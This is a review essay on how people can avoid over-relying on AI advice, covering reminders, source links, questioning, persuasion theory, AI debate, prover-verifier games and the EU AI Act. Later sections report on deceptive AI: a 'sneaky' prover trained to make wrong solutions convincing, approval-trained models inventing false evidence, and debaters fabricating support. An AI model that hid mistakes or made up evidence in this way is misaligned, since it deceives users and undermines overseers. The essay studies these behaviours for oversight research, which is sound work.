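In Bo's second task, people estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than their first guess. One group saw all of GPT-4o's working except the last calculation, which they had to do themselves. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. Discernment barely changed, from 6 points to 10. Many people apparently ignored the advice because using it had become a chore. This version also nearly doubled the time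 they spent on the advice relative to their first guess. The reminder had no clear effect on discernment in this task.

None of this made people's confidence a reliable sign that they had decided correctly. Across all the groups, confidence in the LSAT answers rose more when people wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. The reminder group was a partial exception, because following wrong advice raised their confidence less than following correct advice did.

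### Links to sources

A link lets people check an AI system's answer against a source. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues asked 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each one, and half of its answers were wrong. The researchers showed the answers with an explanation, three links, both or neither. People could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

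| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was correct | Agreed when it was wrong | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discernment starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, but not significantly.

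Links made people agree more with correct answers and less with wrong ones, and here the difference was significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the links removed most of their effect on wrong answers, although it also raised agreement with correct ones. With links, people took about 11 seconds longer per question when the answer was correct and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. That is a sensible use of time, since people who found that a source contradicted the answer had a conflict to resolve.

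However, most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. When the AI was wrong, people who had opened a link were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not. Those who opened links also spent about twice as long on each question. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so we can't credit the whole difference to the sources. The same is true of the people who clicked to check in Liao and Sundar's study.

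When people opened a link, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were mostly accurate. Perhaps they did not read far enough to find the relevant figure. Links also raised people's confidence when the answer was wrong, from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said that having links made an answer more credible, so even links that nobody reads may make a false claim more believable.

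### Contradictions and second attempts

An explanation can also reveal that an answer is wrong by contradicting it. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did this. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it was inconsistent, and 73% when there was no explanation. An inconsistency therefore roughly cancelled the extra agreement that a consistent explanation produced, but most people still accepted the answer. Only three explanations were inconsistent, all by accident, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

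Users can sometimes expose a contradiction by asking again. In a smaller study described in the same paper, 16 people answered three questions with ChatGPT, then revisited them with a list of suggested follow-ups, such as telling ChatGPT that it was wrong and should try again. One person noticed that ChatGPT had changed the date of Tesla's first car from 2008 to 2006. After three more rounds of questions, the person reached the correct answer.

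People changed only 3 of 47 answers in the second round, all for the better. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself, but a system can repeat a mistake as easily as a correct answer. Checking sources seemed to help more. In 7 of the 11 cases across both rounds where someone was right and ChatGPT was wrong, the person had checked a source.

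### Questions instead of verdicts

An AI system can ask a question that helps the user reach a verdict, instead of giving one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* with 204 people, who judged whether the reasoning in socially divisive statements was logically valid. For example, someone might claim that crime rose after a mayor took office, so the mayor must have caused the rise. The system could explain that one event can follow another without being caused by it, or it could ask, "If crime rose after the mayor took office, does it follow that the mayor caused the rise?"

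People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback, even though the explanations came from a system that was always right, and anyone who believed them would have done very well. Having to answer a question may have made people think about the argument instead of skimming an explanation.

But because the system was always right, the experiment shows only how people use good guidance. Discernment also includes resisting a system that is wrong, and the experiment can't show whether questions help with that.

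In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a mistake, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. People first judged how ready the work was. One group then had to pick a step and say what the AI must have assumed about the project. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then judged the work again.

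Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it did not make the task more mentally demanding. Also asking about a failed step gave no further benefit and may have done harm. Users thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two questions by asking its customers would probably pick the less effective one. Lower overreliance is only part of what a user needs, though, because someone could avoid relying on flawed drafts by rejecting every draft, including the good ones.

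A deceptive system could ask questions too. *Critical Inker* (2026) describes a writing assistant that lists the logical flaws in an essay, then asks the writer questions that steer them towards each flaw. The writer learns something if the list is right, but if someone changed only the list, filling it with imaginary flaws, the same method could lead the writer to abandon a sound argument.

Questions can also contain false information. Suppose a chatbot asks a patient, "Why do you think the regulator withdrew this drug after three weeks?" when the regulator did no such thing. The patient may look for reasons without asking whether it happened. Any answer she finds will be her own, which could make it harder to give up than something a chatbot told her. But deep canvassing, which also asks people for their own views, persuaded fewer people in Hackenburg's experiments than giving them facts.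 A direct test would present the same false claim either as a statement or within a question and compare how often people believed it.

Questions written in advance are probably safer, because nobody can aim them at a particular conclusion. *Questions* (2025) offers a taxonomy for designing a "reflection machine", which would question people as they made decisions. Such a machine could always ask what evidence would change the user's mind, whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. But a general question is less likely to point to the actual mistake than one written for the case, and people could come to ignore it as easily as a standard warning.

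### Training people to spot bad arguments

All of these measures depend on the system's designers, who may not want to help. Users could apply training wherever they got their advice. But the lessons in logic that Danry and colleagues recommended in 2025 can't help users spot a valid argument that starts from a false premise, such as an invented vote in parliament, because its logic has no flaw. Training could even backfire if people assumed that a valid argument's conclusion must be true.

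It is also unclear how much training would add. Danry's participants were less convinced by invalid explanations even without training. But according to the MIT Media Lab's summary, those explanations were unrelated to the headline, a fairly easy flaw to see. Lessons in logic would be more useful for flaws that people tend to miss. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026) uses a series of questions to teach people about such flaws.

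Software can also point out flaws as people read. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) describes a browser extension that uses a language model to detect fallacies and suggests searches readers could run. The model was right 84% of the time on average. In an experiment with 18 people on an online forum, the extension made them more attentive to comments, but also more cynical about them.

Cynicism is harmful if it extends to sound arguments, and false alarms could encourage it. Suppose 20 of 100 comments contain a fallacy, and the software correctly judges 84% of the flawed comments and 84% of the sound ones. It will flag about 17 flawed comments and 13 sound ones. More than two in five of its warnings will be wrong, so a reader who trusts them all is again relying too much on AI.

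People may not learn much from an AI that checks claims for them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month. Talking to an AI improved their accuracy at judging possible misinformation by 21%, but by the fourth week their accuracy without it had fallen by 15.3%. The group was small, and the decline could have several causes. Still, people who can judge claims only with an AI's help are unprotected when it is absent or wrong. The researchers suggest combining immediate corrections with questions that make people practise the reasoning themselves.

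### Comparing the measures

The table shows how much advice people followed with and without each measure. The tasks and the AI systems' errors differed too much to rank the measures by the size of their effects. The figures for correct advice in the meal experiment are estimates from its averages. Only the reminder and the links reduced reliance on wrong advice without reducing reliance on correct advice, and the reminder did so in only one of its two tasks. With each measure, people still followed more than a third of the wrong advice.

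| Measure | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice followed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing first, waiting or clicking (meals) | 64% → 48% | about 72% → 67% | Up to 30 seconds' wait; more complex to use |
| Reminder to verify (LSAT) | 56% → 44% | 66% → 71% | Little extra time; advice seemed less helpful |
| Uncertain words highlighted (LSAT) | 56% → 38% | 66% → 52% | More time; advice seemed less accurate and less helpful |
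| Answer left unstated (LSAT) | 56% → 37% | 66% → 58% | Much more time; advice seemed less helpful |
| Last calculation left out (jars) | 85% → 57% | 91% → 67% | Nearly double the relative time |
| Links added to a bare answer (facts) | 78% → 68% | 67% → 73% | 11 to 30 seconds per question |
| Links added to an explanation (facts) | 83% → 77% | 78% → 80% | 13 to 23 seconds per question |
| Questions instead of explanations (logic) | Not tested, as the AI was always right | Better at recognising flawed statements | Users must work out the answer |

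## Constraints on the system, rival accounts and rules

All of these measures leave an AI system free to make up its story after it has seen the facts. In the theory of model persuasion, that freedom gives a persuader much of his power. Aina shows that making him speak before seeing the facts does little to protect listeners if he can offer several stories and let them choose one later.

### Stories announced before the facts

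In Aina's example, a politician called Bob wants voters to see him as the rightful president whatever the official result. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 70% chance that Bob will be the rightful winner. According to the official account, the count is 99% reliable. Bob's party says the election is rigged, and that officials will declare him the winner only 1% of the time if he really wins, but half the time if he really loses. Once the result is announced, the voter adopts whichever story fits it better.

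| What the voter heard before the election | Belief in Bob if officials say he won | Belief in Bob if officials say he lost |
|---|---|---|
| The official account | 99.6% | 2.3% |
| The rigging story | 4.5% | 82.2% |
| Both | 99.6% | 82.2% |

If Bob wins, a voter who has heard both stories uses the official account, because it gave a win a probability of 70% and the rigging story gave it only 16%. If he loses, she uses the rigging story, because it gave a loss a higher probability (84%, against 30% in the official account). Both results leave her more convinced than before that Bob is the rightful president. A voter who initially thought this 30% likely would end up below 1% after either result, so the same two stories move the two voters' beliefs further apart.

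A single story can't do this. Under any one story, the voter's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely the story makes each result, must average 70%. If one result raises her belief, the other must lower it. Bob could still mislead her with the rigging story alone, but an official victory would then count against him. Adding the official account removes that risk.

Even a persuader with many stories has limits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam proved that the further a story moves a belief, the less well it can fit the data. Aina shows that a persuader can produce a chosen belief for each possible result only if the highest possible fits of the stories that produce those beliefs add up to at least 1. Suppose a financial adviser wants an investor to feel certain that the market will rise, whether its past returns were good or bad. The fit of a story that makes him certain can be no higher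 than the probability he gave to a rise beforehand. If that was 70%, the two fits can add up to 1.4, and the adviser can succeed by saying both that early success tends to last and that what goes down must come up. If it was 30%, they can add up to only 0.6, and the same two stories would convince him that the market will fall.

These limits don't further protect a listener who already has a default interpretation. Aina finds that a persuader who announces several stories to such a listener in advance can produce the same beliefs as one who waits for the facts. This is because each story has to fit its own result at least as well as the default does, and the default's probabilities for all the results already add up to 1.

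Before the 2020 US presidential election, Donald Trump alleged that the vote could be rigged against him. Aina cites surveys that asked voters how confident they were that their own votes would be counted accurately. The gap between Democrats and Republicans grew from 10.9 points before the result to 51.7 points after it. The wider gap fits the theory, but supporters of a losing candidate usually lose some confidence in the count, and the surveys can't show which story anyone adopted or why.

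A chatbot can easily hedge in the same way. If a user asks whether banning phones in schools will reduce bullying, it might say that reports of bullying could fall because pupils have fewer ways to bully each other, or rise because they feel safer telling a teacher. Either result would then seem to show that the ban works, so saving this answer and comparing it with what happens next won't help her. She needs to ask the chatbot which result would count against the ban, and save the reply.

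### Predictions and held-back data

Researchers use a similar safeguard called preregistration. Before they see the results, they record in a dated document their hypothesis and how they will test it, so nobody can mistake a later story for a prediction. This constrains them only if they also state what result would count against the hypothesis. If they list several hypotheses with opposite predictions, they have the same freedom that Bob had with his two stories.

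When the data already exist, researchers can look for a pattern in one part and test it on a part they have held back. Suppose a café owner notes whether trade was good or bad on each of 20 days and asks a chatbot what explains it. The good days come at random, like heads in coin tosses. The chatbot tries 50 explanations, such as rain, paydays and football matches. Each has only a 2% chance of matching 15 or more of the 20 days, but if they are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one will.

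Suppose the chatbot picks football, which matched 15 of 20 days, and claims that trade follows the fixtures 75% of the time. On 20 new days, we would expect football to match about 10.

| | First 20 days | Next 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Days that match the football story | 15 | 10 |
| Fit compared with pure chance | 14 times better | 18 times worse |

The football story looked good only because the chatbot had chosen it to match the first 20 days. Over all 40 days, chance fits the data slightly better.

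The test works properly only once. If the football explanation fails and the chatbot tries others until one passes, it is fitting its story to the new days too. An AI agent can make many such attempts in minutes, so it is safer for someone else to keep the held-back data. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of past events that a researcher thinks she is holding back. Waiting for new data avoids that problem, but people often ask chatbots to explain a single event that will never happen again.

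### Two AI debaters and a human judge

Another approach is to have a second model argue against the first. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the stories but the human judges could not, so software marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

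People chose the right answer 60% of the time without help, 78% with the single adviser and 88% after a debate. When a single adviser misled them, it was most often because they hadn't got the key quotations from it. In a debate, supplying those quotations helps the opponent's case. For example, if one adviser claims that a captain trusts his crew and quotes him saying so, the opponent could quote a later page where he locks up their weapons.

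Khan and colleagues also ran the test with AI judges. More persuasive debaters made these judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. The AI judges did worse without quotations because they were easier to lie to. Khan and colleagues warn that if a judge can't check evidence, the debater with the wrong answer can invent a version of the story that supports that answer.

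The conditions suited debate well. All the evidence was in one short text, and the researchers used a question only if everyone who had read the text without a time limit agreed on the answer. Two later studies used harder material.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The debaters and single advisers, all GPT-4o, had relevant sources and cited them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments and had no source text that the judges lacked.

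| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Little-known science, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Little-known science, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate clearly outperformed the single adviser for people with mainstream views (71% against 56%). The difference was smaller for sceptics (69% against 64%) and, according to the main text, not significant (p = 0.2). A caption gives a p-value below 0.01, but the main text is more believable because the difference is only about one standard error.

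The gain in the science study looks larger than it probably is. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the improvement could have come from people abandoning a wrong first impression and guessing. The percentages imply a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than chance. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with people who had also discussed a debate with others, accuracy was 61.3%, which is harder to attribute to luck. Confidence also helped predict accuracy, since judgments made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time.

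These comparisons may have little bearing on reliable chatbots. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof (2026)* points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser. But the experimenters made that adviser wrong half the time. Based on the counts in Rahman and colleagues' study, people followed the adviser in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be 79% accurate, better than the 70% they reached after a debate. On these figures, debate leads to more accurate judgments than a single adviser only when the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time, as it might be on a very hard question or when someone has set it up to mislead.

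Debate could make judgments less accurate if a cheap AI system replaces the human judge. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller language model, from 72% to 48%. Weak judges may need a different format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight (2026)*, two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. This helped the weakest AI judge more than debate did (by 6.3% on average), but helped stronger judges slightly less than debate did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)* cites research from 2025 in which debate did better than the other methods tested, though every method succeeded less often as the supervised system became more capable.

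### When rivals cancel each other out

Schwartzstein and Sunderam proved a result about rival persuaders that seems to imply that debate should not help at all, because the rivals cancel out what people would have learned from the facts.

But their theory assumes the listener already has all the facts, while the debaters in these experiments could supply new ones. A judge who learns that the captain locked up the weapons has evidence she lacked before, and a false story now has to fit it. This is probably why quotations helped so much. An opponent without checkable evidence is less useful, as when ChatGPT argued both sides about Joe Torre's ranking.

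A debate about why reports of bullying rose after a phone ban would be closer to the theory, unless one of the chatbots added a new fact, such as what happened in schools without a ban. None of these experiments tested debates in which both sides only interpret facts the judge already has. Researchers could test such debates by showing some judges the whole text beforehand and others only what the debaters quoted.

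### Explanations that a weaker reader can check

Developers can also train a system to explain its answers so that mistakes are easier to find. Merely telling it to be accurate weakens its false arguments but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to check.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems. They used a larger language model, the prover, to write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge whether each was correct. The training went as follows:

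1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practised two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing. In the "sneaky" role, it earned one for wrong solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. The verifier trained again on solutions from all the rounds so far, and the cycle repeated.

As the verifier became harder to fool, the helpful prover had to write solutions that were hard to imitate with wrong ones. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though the training had used only an AI verifier. But they became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training also produced a system that was better at hiding its mistakes.

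The researchers know the correct answer, so this method does not reward the helpful prover for making a wrong one convincing, unlike the training for approval that Wen and colleagues studied.

Training the prover to write checkable solutions made it less accurate, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that this prover got about 60% of problems right, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. The less accurate system could still be the better choice. Suppose each system solves 100 problems, and a reader spots none of the more accurate system's 20 mistakes but 30 of the checkable system's 40. With the checkable system, she is left with 10 unnoticed mistakes instead of 20, but has 30 problems to solve again.

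Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by splitting the work between two language models. They trained the solver only to get answers right, and the translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a verifier could check, while keeping the same answer. They also trained the translator in a sneaky role. On the test problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions were 56.9% accurate, whereas a system trained by a method similar to the older one scored 22.3%.

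That last figure is far below the 60% of the original, so the comparison may make the new method look better than it is. Kim and Lee suggest that the older method may also have done worse because its prover could not reason before writing its solution. They used small, old language models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

An explanation can be checkable without being faithful to the system's reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues say that their method helps a reader verify a solution without showing how the prover reasoned, and a separate translator widens the gap between the explanation and that reasoning. This gap matters little for a maths problem, but it matters more to someone who wants to know why a system turned down her loan.

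Both methods also need problems with known answers. Researchers have these for school maths and many programming tasks, but rarely for disputed causal stories. To train a verifier to recognise the right explanation of the bullying reports, they would first need to know that explanation themselves.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some misleading systems. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers selling such systems as well as using them. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) summarise the ban as covering systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The techniques must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The Act itself, quoted in part in Inside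 Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, requires the distortion to be "material".

An honest but wrong explanation does not meet the first condition. ChatGPT and Gemini told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, advice that could have done serious harm. But nothing suggests that either system deliberately used a deceptive technique, so the ban would probably not apply, however many patients followed the advice.

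The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even when nobody intends to manipulate, which seems to contradict this. The two readings are compatible if "purposefully" describes the technique and "effect" describes what the technique does to people. A company that used a deceptive technique to sell subscriptions could then break the law without intending the resulting harm. The ban would still not cover a system that simply got a fact wrong.

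Training models to win approval is a harder case. Wen and colleagues' language models learned to invent convincing evidence for wrong answers, although nobody had asked them to. A regulator might call that a deceptive technique, while the developer could reply that it wasn't done on purpose. The European Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

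Deliberate deception can also be legal under Article 5 if it does too little harm. An owner who secretly told a chatbot to spread false stories about phone bans would probably meet the first condition. A regulator would still have to show that the stories had distorted people's behaviour, or were meant to, and that significant harm was likely. Changing people's opinions might not be enough. The guidelines also exclude "lawful persuasion" from the ban, so it could be hard to act against a causal story in which every stated fact is true.
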